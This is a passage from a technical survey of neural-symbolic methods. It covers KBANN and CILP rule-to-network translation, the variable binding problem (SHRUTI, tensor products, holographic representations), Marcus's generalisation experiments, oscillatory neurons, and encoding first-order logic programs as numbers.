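6. **Add links** of weight zero between all units in neighbouring levels.
7. **Perturb** every weight and bias by a tiny random amount, so that similar units do not stay identical.

The first two steps copy the rules. The rest let training revise them. A link of weight zero has no effect at the start, but backpropagation can strengthen it and so add a condition that the expert forgot.

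### Exact logic against usable slope

The size of w determines how far the total input, after subtracting the bias, is from zero. For a rule with three conditions, the bias is 2.5w, so this total is 3w − 2.5w = w/2 when all three inputs are 1, and 2w − 2.5w = −w/2 when exactly one input is 0.

| w | Output, all three hold | Output, one fails | Slope | w × slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
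| 9 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |

The last column gives the factor by which the backward pass multiplies an error when propagating it from the unit to one of its inputs. At w = 20 the unit is almost a perfect logic gate, but less than a thousandth of the error reaches the input, and less than a millionth remains after two such rules.

At w = 4 the error gets through easily, but the logic becomes unreliable when rules feed other rules. Suppose three units with outputs of 0.88 supply the conditions of another three-condition rule. The total is 3 × 4 × 0.88 − 10, about 0.57, and the output is 0.64. If three units with outputs of 0.64 feed a third level, the total is about −2.3 and the output is 0.09, which is close to false even though every condition holds. Towell and Shavlik describe the translated network as making the same classifications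 as the rules, but at w = 4 that can fail from the third level up. At w = 9 the output settles near 0.98 however many levels there are, but the slope is much smaller.

Towell and Shavlik ran into a related problem at the output. Their networks start with outputs near 0 or 1, even when the rules are wrong. With the squared loss, an output y that should be d receives an error signal of (y − d) · y(1 − y). If the correct output is 0, an output of 0.88 gets a signal of about 0.09, while an output of 0.99995 gets only 0.00005, so the network corrects its worst mistakes most slowly. In ordinary networks, this slow correction limits the damage from a few mislabelled examples.

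To fix this, Towell and Shavlik used the cross-entropy loss, which for one output is −[d · log y + (1 − d) · log(1 − y)]. Its derivative cancels the slope of the output unit and leaves an error signal of y − d, up to a constant. The two wrong outputs now have error signals of 0.88 and 0.99995. Towell and Shavlik found that this improved both training time and accuracy on new examples. But the cancellation happens only at the output. Each rule unit further down still multiplies the error by its own slope, so cross-entropy would not have solved the problem in a network with w = 20.

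In another system, from 1989, Li-Min Fu used exact, non-differentiable units for the "or" parts of a rule network and trained the two kinds of layer by different methods. The system worked well in a test on medical diagnosis. Towell and Shavlik objected that it depended on a special learning procedure and so could not benefit from better ways of training ordinary networks.

### CILP and a weight that preserves truth

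*The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999) presented CILP, a trainable version of the Core Method's network. CILP keeps the hidden unit for each rule and the feedback links, but its units use an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The feedback links have a fixed weight of 1, and the system uses them only to draw inferences, so backpropagation doesn't run through the loop.

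CILP counts a value above some limit A as true and a value below −A as false. The weights have to be large enough that no value ever lands in between. França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2014), in *Fast relational learning using bottom clause propositionalization with artificial neural networks*, give the condition on the weight W:

W ≥ (2/β) · [ln(1 + A) − ln(1 − A)] / [m(A − 1) + A + 1]

Here β is the steepness of the S-shaped function, usually 1, and m is the largest number of conditions in any rule or the largest number of rules with the same conclusion, whichever is greater. For m = 3 and A = 0.8, W has to be at least 3.66. The bias subtracted for a three-condition rule is 1.8W. With W at its minimum, if all three inputs are only just true, at 0.8, the total is 2.4W − 1.8W = 0.6W and the output is exactly 0.8. If two inputs are fully true and the third is only just false, the total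 is −0.6W and the output is −0.8. Truth values are preserved through any number of steps, which KBANN's setting of w = 4 does not ensure.

The formula requires a higher limit A and larger weights as rule sets grow. The denominator must be positive, so with m = 10 the limit A must exceed 9/11, or about 0.82, and with A = 0.9 the weight must be at least 6.5. França and colleagues found that the initial weights could be so large that the slope went to zero and the network did not train properly. CILP++, their successor to CILP, divides all weights and biases in a layer by the largest weight in the network, and again by the square root of the number of units in the layer below.

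França and colleagues present this rescaling as a way to keep the background knowledge intact, but it removes the guarantee. Suppose three rules share a conclusion, each has three conditions, all nine conditions are different, and exactly one condition fails in each rule. With the original weights (A = 0.8, W = 3.66), each rule unit gives about −0.90 and the output unit gives −0.93, which is correctly false. After the rescaling, each rule unit gives only −0.13. The output unit's bias is set for inputs close to −1, so it now outweighs them and the output is +0.38. The rescaled network can be trained, but it must also relearn the logic it started with.

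### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems in molecular biology. The first was to decide whether a stretch of 57 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) is a promoter, a sequence that precedes a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The rules, which a colleague had drawn from the biological literature, were so strict that they recognised no promoters. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. They had 3,190 examples, each 60 nucleotides long, and 23 rules that classified 61% of them correctly, mostly by answering "neither kind of boundary".

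They compared KBANN with six systems that learn from examples alone. One was an ordinary network trained by backpropagation, with a single hidden layer of 23 or 24 units. The others included a decision-tree learner, a nearest-neighbour method and a network without hidden units. For promoters, they trained each system on 105 examples and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 106. For splice junctions, they used ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples. They repeated everything with eleven orderings of the data and ten sets of starting weights, which required 11,660 networks for the promoters.

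KBANN made fewer errors than all six on both problems, though on splice junctions it was only marginally better than backpropagation and one other system. Its advantage was largest with small training sets, where its error rate was about 20 percentage points below the ordinary network's. KBANN needed about 15 promoter examples to come within five points of the error rate it reached with 80, whereas the ordinary network needed more than 50 to come close to its own best. With 80 examples, KBANN's lead was about four points. On splice junctions, with the largest training set, KBANN was two points worse than the ordinary network.

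Towell and Shavlik offered two explanations for that reversal. One is that the splice-junction rules were sparse and had few intermediate conclusions, so they gave the network little to build on. The other is that the rules may have kept the network from reaching a good solution far from where it started. If the second is right, built-in structure has a drawback that appears only when there is enough data to do without it.

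KBANN also did better than systems that revise symbolic rules directly. On promoters it was at least five percentage points more accurate than two of them, EITHER and Labyrinth-k. A third system, FOCL, which can handle rules with variables, had an error rate of 14.2% with 80 training examples, compared with 7.5% for KBANN.

Towell and Shavlik ran two further tests to find the source of the advantage. When they kept the network's layout but replaced the rule weights with random ones, the network learned more slowly and made more errors than KBANN, and did no better than an ordinary network. When they connected an ordinary network mainly to the inputs used in the rules, it improved, but not to KBANN's level. They concluded that the advantage depends on both the layout and the weights, because only the two combined give the network useful intermediate features from the start.

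They also deliberately damaged the promoter rules. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, even when one was added for every two original conditions, since training can weaken a link that does not help. Reversing conditions did much more harm. With 30% of them reversed, KBANN did worse than a network with no rules.

In leave-one-out tests on the promoter problem, França and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.48% for CILP and 92.41% for CILP++. The data sets are small by modern standards, and one research group designed and ran most of the KBANN comparisons. Still, for propositional rules the results go against the pattern that Bader and Hitzler described. A network that kept to the four principles held the knowledge and learned from examples, and the knowledge improved its learning when there was little data.

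### What training does to the rules

A network that is accurate after training may no longer encode the rules it started with. França and colleagues note that the initial weights tend to fade during learning, so they also turn the rules into training examples that keep reinforcing them. This makes sense only if the rules are correct, and it protects the network's behavior on those examples, not the way the weights encode the rules.

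KBANN has two more direct protections. An expert can mark a rule as definitional, and training then leaves its weights alone. Towell and Shavlik did this for some of the splice-junction rules, such as the one that defines a class of nucleotides. They also tried adding a penalty to the loss for each weight that started out as part of a rule:

λ · (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

Here w₀ is the weight's starting value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty on each weight levels off as the weight moves further from w₀, so moving one weight by 4 adds 0.94λ, while moving four weights by 1 each adds 2λ. Training therefore tends to change a few weights a lot and leave the others unchanged, which makes the trained network easier to read as a revised set of rules. Towell and Shavlik did not use the penalty in the DNA experiments described above, though they noted that it had helped in other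 work.

KBANN's rules can also be too rigid. In *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, Opitz and Shavlik removed one rule from a small rule set, gave KBANN the rest, and trained it on every possible example. It still could not learn the target completely. Training can weaken conditions and whole rules, but the number of hidden units is fixed, so there may be no unit free to represent a new rule. Their first remedy, TopGen, looks for the units responsible for the errors and adds new ones there. Its successor, REGENT, evolves a population of networks by combining and mutating their layouts and training each one by backpropagation. Both improved on KBANN, but they search for the right structure outside gradient descent.

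### No cycles and no variables

KBANN accepts only rules without cycles, so B cannot depend on A if A depends on B. Towell and Shavlik imposed this restriction to simplify training and did not regard it as fundamental. Versions of backpropagation for networks with loops already existed, and Shavlik had worked with Richard Maclin on extending KBANN to grammars with recursive rules.

The other restriction is that the rules must be propositional. A rule with variables can be replaced by all of its instances, but with one hidden unit per instance, the giving and selling rules would need over a million units for a hundred names. Towell and Shavlik traced this limit to the learning algorithms of the time, which could not handle variables. They thought KBANN was unlikely to handle them soon, because nobody had a suitable technique for binding variables inside a neural network.

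## Variables and the binding problem

An example shows why variables are hard to bind inside a network. Suppose a network has four input units, one each for red, blue, square and circle, and each unit outputs 1 if its feature appears anywhere in the picture. A red square beside a blue circle turns on all four units, and so does a blue square beside a red circle. The layers above receive the same four numbers in both cases, so the network cannot distinguish the two pictures, whatever its weights.

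Allowing outputs between 0 and 1 does not solve the binding problem. An output of 0.9 from the red unit can show that there is a lot of red in the picture, but not which shape is red. The number could instead serve as a label, with 0.3 for every feature of one object and 0.7 for every feature of the other, but then it would no longer measure strength. The next unit also adds up its inputs, so two features labelled 0.3 give it nearly the same total as one feature labelled 0.7. Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, add that a unit's output is not precise enough to encode a name or an address.

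The same problem arises with facts. The units for John, Josephine and the book are all on for both Gives(john, josephine, book) and Gives(josephine, john, book). When a network holds two facts at once, parts of one can attach to the other. In Shastri and Ajjanagadde's example, a network that holds "John gave Mary Book1" and "Susan bought Car7" also ends up representing the ghost fact "Susan gave John Car7".

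Researchers call this the binding problem, a name that *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces to neuroscience. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) calls variable binding an especially demanding case of the problem, and calls the lack of a binding mechanism the fundamental obstacle to modelling language and abstract reasoning.

### A unit for every combination

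One way to avoid the binding problem is to have a separate unit for each combination of properties. Two colours and two shapes need four units: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. But the relation Gives has three places, so with 1,000 objects it would need 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 units, or a billion, one for each ground atom.

Training is as much of a problem as size. The weights for John's gift to Josephine are separate from the weights for Carl's gift to Anna, so training on one doesn't help the network learn the other. At one gift per second, it would take almost 32 years to show the network every possible gift once.

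A smaller design gives each role its own bank of units, with one unit per object. With 1,000 objects, the three roles of *gives* need 3,000 units. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, compares such banks to the registers of a computer and notes that most networks of the time represented structured data this way. The giving rule now takes 2,000 links, 1,000 from the receiver bank to the owner bank and 1,000 from the thing-given bank to the thing-owned bank. Each link joins two units that stand for the same object.

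However, the banks can represent only one gift at a time. If John gives something to Josephine while Carl gives something to Anna, two units are active in the giver bank and two in the receiver bank, and nothing in the network indicates who gave to whom. Each of the 2,000 links also has its own weight, so training John's links does not affect Carl's. Around 1990, researchers proposed remedies that attach objects to roles temporarily, without a separate connection for each pair.

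### Binding by firing time

SHRUTI, Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network, represents bindings by timing. Each active unit fires once per cycle, and units that fire at the same moment are bound together. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) gives the example of a network of this kind that uses the same neurons for "the lion is larger than the monkey" and "the monkey is larger than the lion", with only the pattern of synchrony differing.

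SHRUTI has a unit for each role of each relation and a unit for each object. A rule consists of links between roles. The giving rule links receiver to owner and thing given to thing owned. The selling rule links owner to seller and thing owned to thing for sale. These four links are enough for any number of objects. A role unit fires one cycle after the unit that drives it, at the same point in the cycle.

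To enter Gives(john, josephine, book), one makes John fire together with the giver role, Josephine with the receiver role, and the book with the thing given, each pair at its own moment in the cycle:

| Moment in the cycle | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 adds | Cycle 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | john, giver | – | – |
| 2 | josephine, receiver | owner | seller |
| 3 | book, thing given | thing owned | thing for sale |

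The network represents Owns(josephine, book) by the second cycle and Can-sell(josephine, book) by the third. John appears in neither conclusion because no link leaves the giver role. If a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, the two inferences take 20. The time depends on the length of the chain, not on the number of rules, because all the rules work in parallel.

Each stored fact acts as a detector for a pattern in time. The detector for a particular act of giving has a unit that switches on only after an unbroken signal lasting a full cycle. The relation supplies the signal, and the pulse of each role interrupts it, but a simultaneous pulse from the object that fills that role in the stored fact cancels the interruption. If Josephine fires together with the giver role but the stored fact has John as the giver, nothing cancels the interruption and the detector stays off.

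However, a 10-millisecond cycle with 1-millisecond pulses has room for at most ten objects. Shastri and Ajjanagadde thought seven was more realistic, since pulses drift. If each link shifts a pulse by up to 5% of its width, seven objects stay distinct through at least four links, and five objects through at least ten. The number of bindings matters much less, because any number of roles can share an object's moment in the cycle. Shastri and Ajjanagadde did not see the limit as a weakness, since people also struggle to keep more than about seven things in mind.

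Representing two gifts at once is a more serious problem. The giver unit would fire with both John and Carl, and the receiver unit with both Josephine and Anna, leaving the same ambiguity about who gave to whom as in the coloured pictures. The basic design can therefore hold only one temporary fact per relation, though Shastri and Ajjanagadde outlined an extension that allows several. Later work from the SHRUTI group addressed a related limit, listed by Bader and Hitzler, on using the same rule more than once. Bader and Hitzler also note that SHRUTI covers only a fragment of first-order logic without function symbols, so it has no terms such as father-of(john).

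SHRUTI's units are simple, but they do not strictly follow the principle of real-valued signals, because the timing of a pulse carries the meaning, not its size. This makes them hard to train by backpropagation. A pulse is either on or off, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect, as with the threshold units earlier. The 1990 report gives no method by which the network could learn rules, and says only that learning them should be no harder than learning any other structured representation in a network. Bader and Hitzler call the Hebbian learning that SHRUTI's developers added in 2003 "very basic".

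Whether brains bind by synchrony is also in dispute. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* reports doubts about whether synchrony is necessary, fast enough and precise enough to keep several objects apart. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus similarly worried that the timing would have to become more and more precise as the number of facts grows. That paper replaces timing with algebraic codes and argues that the ability to tell bindings apart then grows exponentially with the size of the code.

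### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's tensor product representation binds objects to roles without using timing. It codes each role and each filler (the object in the role) as a vector, or list of numbers. A binding unit for every pair of entries, one from the filler and one from the role, outputs the product of the two. To represent several bindings, the network adds their patterns of binding-unit outputs.

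Take two roles and two people:

- giver = (1, 1) and receiver = (1, −1)
- John = (3, 1) and Josephine = (1, 2)

Adding up the vectors of the two people gives (4, 3) whoever the giver is. The four binding units do distinguish the two cases:

| Binding unit | John gives to Josephine | Josephine gives to John |
|---|---|---|
| filler entry 1 × role entry 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| filler entry 1 × role entry 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
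| filler entry 2 × role entry 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| filler entry 2 × role entry 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

To find the giver in the first case, we multiply the units by the giver's entries, add the results for each filler entry, and halve each sum. This gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is John. The receiver's entries give (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is Josephine. We halve the sums because the dot product of each role vector with itself is 2.

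The answers are exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular. More generally, exact answers require the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors with two entries allow at most two such roles. Suppose the thing given has the role vector (1, 0), which is half of giver plus half of receiver. Asking for the giver then returns John plus half of the book. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation, because an overloaded network gives blurred answers instead of failing outright. With three entries, all three role vectors can be linearly independent, so the answers can be exact again.

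Ten on/off entries are enough to give 1,000 objects different patterns, so with three roles, 30 binding units can represent any gift. Giving each possible gift its own unit would take a billion units.

But adding up whole facts can still lose the pairing. In Smolensky's example, each letter of a two-letter string is bound to its position, and the patterns for ax and by add up to the same total as those for ay and bx. In the same way, "John gives to Josephine" plus "Carl gives to Anna" equals "John gives to Anna" plus "Carl gives to Josephine". Binding each whole fact to a further vector keeps its parts together, but it multiplies the number of units again. With ten entries in every vector, one level of binding takes 100 units, two levels take 1,000 and five levels take a million.

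Tensor products depart from the principle of simple units, since a binding unit multiplies two signals, while a standard unit adds up weighted ones. Backpropagation works with such products, as it does with the gates in modern language models, so training can adjust the role vectors, the filler vectors and the weights that read them out. The drawbacks are that tensor products need many units and that gradients become less predictable if many products follow one another.

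### Fixed size at the price of noise

In the early 1990s Tony Plate found a way to stop the growth, which he called holographic reduced representations. Bader and Hitzler mention it among methods that fit structures of varying size into a vector of fixed length. It binds two vectors a and b, each with n entries, by circular convolution:

c_k = Σ_j a_j · b_(k−j)

The positions wrap around, so the last position comes before the first. The n² products are the same as in the tensor product, but each entry of c is the sum of n of them, so c has only n entries. It can therefore fill a role in a larger structure whose vector also has n entries.

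Compressing n² numbers into n loses information. To read out a filler, one reverses the order of the role vector's entries (all except the first) and convolves the result with the bound vector c. If the vectors' entries are random with mean 0 and variance 1/n, each vector has a length of about 1, and the readout is the filler plus noise of about the same length. Every other binding stored in c adds about as much noise power again. A clean-up step then compares the noisy vector with the vectors of all known objects and picks the closest.

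For a gift with three bindings, the right object scores about 1 in this comparison, while the wrong objects score around 0 with a spread of roughly √(4/n). With n = 1,000, the spread is 0.06 and the best of 999 wrong objects typically scores about 0.2, so mistakes are very rare. With n = 50, the spread is 0.28 and the best wrong object scores about 0.9, so mistakes are common. Each level of nesting adds noise, though it adds no units.

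Like the tensor product, this method relaxes the principle of simple units, and its products and sums have usable gradients. Only the clean-up needs care, because picking the closest object is an all-or-nothing step that blocks the gradient. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) reports that researchers had begun to use vector methods like Plate's in trainable networks, which in effect learn to use variable binding.

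### Processing structure and learning to process it

Tensor products show that a network can hold structure and work on it. Smolensky treated whether training would arrive at such a representation as a separate question. He warned that a generous representation "may essentially solve the problem in advance". But he argued against leaving the representation to learning, because the learning methods of the time did not seem powerful enough and researchers would still have to explain whatever a network learned. With the representation supplied, researchers could start studying how networks learn the operations on it.

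Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that ordinary networks would not learn the general rule that the output equals the input. In his main experiment, a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs had to copy its input. It succeeded when he trained it on all 1,024 patterns of zeros and ones, but when he trained it only on patterns ending in 0, it failed on those ending in 1. Given ten ones, it output nine ones and a zero. Changing the size of the training steps, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help. People who see a few such examples consistently expect the output to match the input.

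A network trained to copy even binary numbers fails on odd ones because backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the signal it carries. In even numbers the last input unit always outputs 0, so the weights leading out of it never change from their random starting values. The last output unit always has a target of 0, so it learns to stay off. The weights feeding each output unit also change independently of the other output units, so copying nine digits correctly provides no evidence about the tenth. Marcus did not call the network's answer wrong, since it fits every training example, but he argued that people generalise differently.

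The giving rule requires the same copying, this time of whoever is in the receiver bank to the owner bank. If each person has a separate unit, the network learns nothing about copying the thousandth recipient from training on the other 999. Marcus found the same failure in sentences. He trained a recurrent network with one unit per word on "a rose is a rose", "a tulip is a tulip" and so on, then tested it on "a blicket is a", and it never predicted "blicket".

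Several replies are possible, and Marcus considered most of them:

- **Networks can approximate any function.** Marcus agreed that suitable weights exist. His claim was about what training finds.
- **People have more experience.** He first trained a network to copy all ten digits, and then to reverse the order of the digits in even numbers. It still failed to reverse odd numbers.
- **Objects can share features, so that no object is entirely new.** Marcus answered that new objects often have new features, and that shared features bring back the binding problem. Suppose Arthur is units 1 and 2, Victoria is 3 and 4, Penny is 1 and 3, and Mike is 2 and 4. The answer "Arthur and Victoria" then turns on the same four units as "Penny and Mike".
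- **A different design can copy anything.** A single linear unit with a weight of 1 copies any number, and a device that passes the digits one by one through the same connection copies any string. Marcus accepted this, but said that such networks implement variables and a copying operation instead of replacing them. He counted SHRUTI among the networks that can extend rules to new objects.

The reply about design matters most for Bader and Hitzler's claim. Marcus limits his result to models that train each weight independently, but many networks reuse the same weights at several positions or time steps. These networks can follow all four principles and still train by backpropagation. Whether they contain variables is partly a matter of definition.

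In *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic*, Phillips tested whether reusing weights helps a network handle an object in a new position. The networks had to reproduce a pair of objects, but one of the five objects never came second during training. A network without loops has separate weights for the two positions, so it has no basis for recognising that object in second place. A recurrent network takes in the objects one after the other through the same weights. After 50 training examples it reproduced 76% of the pairs with that object in second place, and after 200 it reproduced all of them. The object had appeared in first place during training, unlike Marcus's "blicket", which no training sentence contained. Phillips still concluded that neither kind of network is systematic in general when each object has its own unit.

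Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, ran a newer version of the copying test. The networks had to copy five digits, but the training data never had a 1 in position 1, a 2 in position 2, and so on. They compared an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates), a transformer, and a transformer with built-in tensor products. With little training data, the designs with more structure did better on the missing combinations. The same was true in an ordinary copying test, though all three networks eventually got everything right. So multiplication can make structure easier to learn as well as to represent, at least on a very simple task. But built-in products are not always necessary, since trained language models have been found to contain binding mechanisms that nobody designed.

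### Oscillating units that train by backpropagation

SHRUTI's combination of synchrony and weak learning is not inevitable. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built a network whose units rotate smoothly instead of firing in pulses. It is based on a model from physics, in which each unit i has a phase θ_i, an angle that changes at the rate

ω_i + Σ_j J_ij · sin(θ_j − θ_i)

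Here ω_i is the unit's own speed and J_ij is the strength of the link from unit j. A positive J_ij turns unit i towards unit j, and a negative one turns it away. If two units are 1 radian apart and linked with a strength of 1, each turns towards the other at a rate of sin(1) = 0.84. Units that represent parts of the same object can therefore synchronize.

Miyato and colleagues replaced the angle with a vector of length 1 that has several entries. The network updates all the vectors over several steps, rescaling them to length 1 after each one. The next layer receives the lengths of weighted sums of these vectors. If both weights are 1, two vectors that point the same way add up to a length of 2, and two that point in opposite directions cancel to 0, so the length measures how closely the units agree. Every step has a usable slope, so gradient descent on the task adjusts the link strengths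 and the rotation speeds.

This only partly follows the principle of real-valued signals, because each unit sends a direction rather than a single number, and the principle of limited recursion, because the units influence each other repeatedly within a layer. The outputs stay in a small range, which helps training.

In one test, Miyato and colleagues had the oscillating network separate the objects in a picture without any labelled examples. On artificial scenes with textured objects, it scored 88.5 on a measure of how well its groups match the true objects, where 100 is a perfect match. The best comparison method, which reserves a separate slot for each object, scored 92.9. The oscillating network led by 87.7 to 86.5 on scenes with unfamiliar shapes and materials, but trailed by 77.0 to 86.2 on scenes with camouflaged objects. On photographs, which earlier networks based on synchrony had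 handled poorly, it beat all the compared methods on one collection, but a recent slot-based method did better on another.

In the other main test, the networks learned to solve Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, then were tested on harder ones with 17 to 34. The oscillating network solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles, compared with 5.2% for a standard transformer and 62.1% for the best earlier method. Much of the gain came from taking 128 steps at test time instead of the 16 used in training, which raised the network's accuracy from 17% to 52%. A similar network without oscillating units went from 14% to 34% with extra steps. The rest of the gain came from starting each puzzle from 4,096 random states and keeping the answer with the lowest "energy", a number that falls as the units come into agreement.

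These results show that phase-like signals and gradient training can work together. Miyato and colleagues did not test whether their network can apply the giving rule to new people, which is a different task from grouping the parts of an object or solving a Sudoku. They expect the network to do badly on memory tasks, because a vector whose length is always 1 cannot show whether a feature is present.

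Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, describe a design that might fill that gap. Threshold units represent how strongly a neuron fires, and oscillating units handle the exchange of information between neurons. They proved that the system has a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the network runs. They also showed that the oscillating units can act as a correction to the weights between the threshold units, so the phases can change how strongly one threshold unit affects another without changing the stored weights.

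## Nested terms and infinite models in bounded numbers

The binding methods described so far represent a finite number of objects across a finite set of units. Function symbols make the number of objects infinite, so no network can have a unit for every ground atom.

A program with three rules, in which s(x) stands for the number after x, is enough to show the difficulty:

- Even(0)
- Even(s(x)) if Odd(x)
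- Odd(x) if not Even(x)

With 2 as shorthand for s(s(0)), its intended model, the set of atoms that it should make true, is {Even(0), Odd(1), Even(2), Odd(3), …}.

One could cut the program off at some number, write out the remaining rule instances and build a propositional network from them. Witzel (2005) rejected this option in *Integrating First-Order Logic Programs And Connectionist Systems*, partly because the input and output layers would grow with every added atom. The alternative is to encode the truth values of all the atoms in the digits of a single number.

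### A set of facts as a number

In 1999, Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr proposed such a packing as a first-order version of the Core Method. The propositional version gives each atom its own unit. They number the ground atoms 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give atom l the value 4^(−l). The code of a set is the sum of its members' values. If the order is Even(0), Odd(0), Even(1), Odd(1) and so on, the set {Even(0), Odd(1)} contains atoms 1 and 4, so its code is 1/4 + 1/256, or about 0.254. In base 4 this is 0.1001, where digit l is 1 if atom l is true and 0 if it is false.

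Base 2 is more compact, but it makes some codes ambiguous. Atom 1 alone would have the code 1/2, and so would the set of all the other atoms, because 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. In base 4, all the other atoms add up to only 1/12. Sets that contain atom 1 therefore have codes between 0.25 and 0.333, and sets without it have codes between 0 and 0.083. Each range splits again according to atom 2, and so on forever. The codes form a version of the Cantor set, a collection of points with gaps at every scale.

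The gaps between codes let a smooth network make a yes-or-no distinction. No set of atoms has a code between 0.083 and 0.25, so the network's output can change gradually over that interval without giving a half-true answer for any set of atoms.

One number soon runs out of digits, so in 2007 Bader, Hitzler and colleagues, in *A Fully Connectionist Model Generator for Covered First-Order Logic Programs*, spread the atoms over several. They used two for the even and odd program. Even(n) adds 4^(−(n+1)) to the first number, e, and Odd(n) adds the same amount to the second, o. The intended model then has the code

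e = 1/4 + 1/64 + … = 4/15 ≈ 0.267
o = 1/16 + 1/256 + … = 1/15 ≈ 0.067

For this program, the consequence operator becomes simple arithmetic. Odd(n) holds exactly when Even(n) fails, so the new o is 1/3 − e, where 1/3 is the code for "true of every number". Even(n+1) holds when Odd(n) does, which moves every digit of o one place to the right and so divides it by 4. The fact Even(0) adds 1/4:

e′ = 1/4 + o/4
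o′ = 1/3 − e

Starting from the empty set, repeated application gives:

| Step | e | o | Even is true of | Odd is true of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0 | every number |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.083 | every number | all except 0 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0 | all except 1 | nothing |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0, 2 | 1, 3 |

Each step permanently settles one more atom, starting with Even(0) at step 1, Odd(0) at step 2 and Even(1) at step 3. This is because the conclusion of every rule instance comes later in the numbering than its conditions. A program that allows such a numbering is acyclic. Acyclic programs converge to the same fixed point from any starting set, even if they contain negation.

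### What continuity rules out

Funahashi's theorem guarantees an approximating network for these codes only if the encoded operator is continuous, meaning that nearly equal codes give nearly equal results. Sets with nearly equal codes agree on all the early atoms, so the operator is continuous exactly when, for any input set, finitely many of its truth values determine whether a given atom appears in the output.

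The even and odd program meets the condition, since Odd(7) depends only on Even(7). The giving rule, "Owns(y, z) if Gives(x, y, z)", does not meet it once the language has infinitely many terms. Suppose a set contains only the fact that someone gave Josephine the book, and this atom comes very late in the numbering. The set's code is then almost 0, which is the code of the empty set. But the operator returns Owns(josephine, book) for this set and not for the empty set. Choosing a giver whose atom comes even later brings the two codes closer together, but the outputs stay the same distance apart. The function therefore jumps at 0, so no continuous function can match it.

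In the rule "whoever receives a thing owns it", the giver, x, occurs in the condition but not in the conclusion. Logicians call x a local variable, and they call a program without local variables covered. Bader and colleagues restricted their system to covered programs, so it excludes even this ordinary rule.

### From an existence proof to a network

Witzel's project thesis showed how to read a standard sigmoid network off a covered program. The example was a shorter program, "Even(0)" and "Even(s(x)) if not Even(x)", with codes in base 3:

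1. For an error below 0.02, only the first three atoms of the output matter, and the first two atoms of the input determine them.
2. Those two input atoms have four combinations of truth values, so all possible input codes lie in four short intervals. On each interval the output is treated as constant, at 0.481, 0.444, 0.370 and 0.333.
3. Three threshold units, one in each gap between the intervals, produce the three drops.
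4. Sigmoids replace the thresholds. To add no more than 0.01 to the error, they must multiply the distance from their midpoints by 84, 37 and 84.

Each additional atom makes the narrowest gaps three times narrower, so the steepest sigmoids must be at least three times steeper. With ten atoms the steepness factor would be about 180,000, and a sigmoid that steep is flat almost everywhere, like a threshold unit. Witzel also tried units that respond only to inputs near a preferred value, but their slope was zero for all other inputs, and backpropagation needs a nonzero slope.

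This program needs only one linear unit, not three, because its exact function is the straight line 1/2 − x/3, which covers all infinitely many atoms. Witzel noticed the straight line and deliberately ignored it, because other programs are not so simple. Negating or shifting every atom is linear in these codes, but a rule such as "C(x) if A(x) and B(x)" requires the network to compare the codes of A and B digit by digit, and isolating single digits takes steep units.

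### Sixteen atoms in 32 bits

Each atom takes one base-4 digit, or two bits, so a 32-bit number can hold only 16 atoms, as Bader and colleagues point out. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant bits, enough for about 12 atoms.

Training is harder than storage because the atoms have such unequal values. The first is worth 4^15, or about a billion, times as much as the sixteenth, so under the squared loss a mistake about the first adds about 10^18 times as much to the loss. A network whose loss on an example is one millionth may have every atom from the fifth onwards wrong. In a propositional network, by contrast, a mistake about any atom adds the same amount to the loss.

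Every code lies between 0 and 1/3, so the encoding follows the principle of small activation ranges. But that principle was meant to keep signals on a similar scale. Here one unit carries signals of very different sizes, and no rescaling can separate them.

### FineBlend

FineBlend, a system by Bader and colleagues, spreads the atoms over as many numbers as are needed for the required precision. At the extreme of one atom per number, this would be the propositional encoding again.

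The hidden layer works like a lookup table. Each input is a pair of numbers, so it is a point in a square. The truth values of Even(0) and Odd(0) divide the square into four smaller squares, those of Even(1) and Odd(1) divide each of these into four more, and so on. Each hidden unit has a position in the square and a stored answer. For any input, the unit for its region outputs 1 and all the others output 0, an arrangement called winner-take-all, so the network returns that unit's answer. In the smallest useful network for the program, the unit for "Even(0) and Odd(0) are both false" stores (0.25, 0.25), meaning that both become true at the next step.

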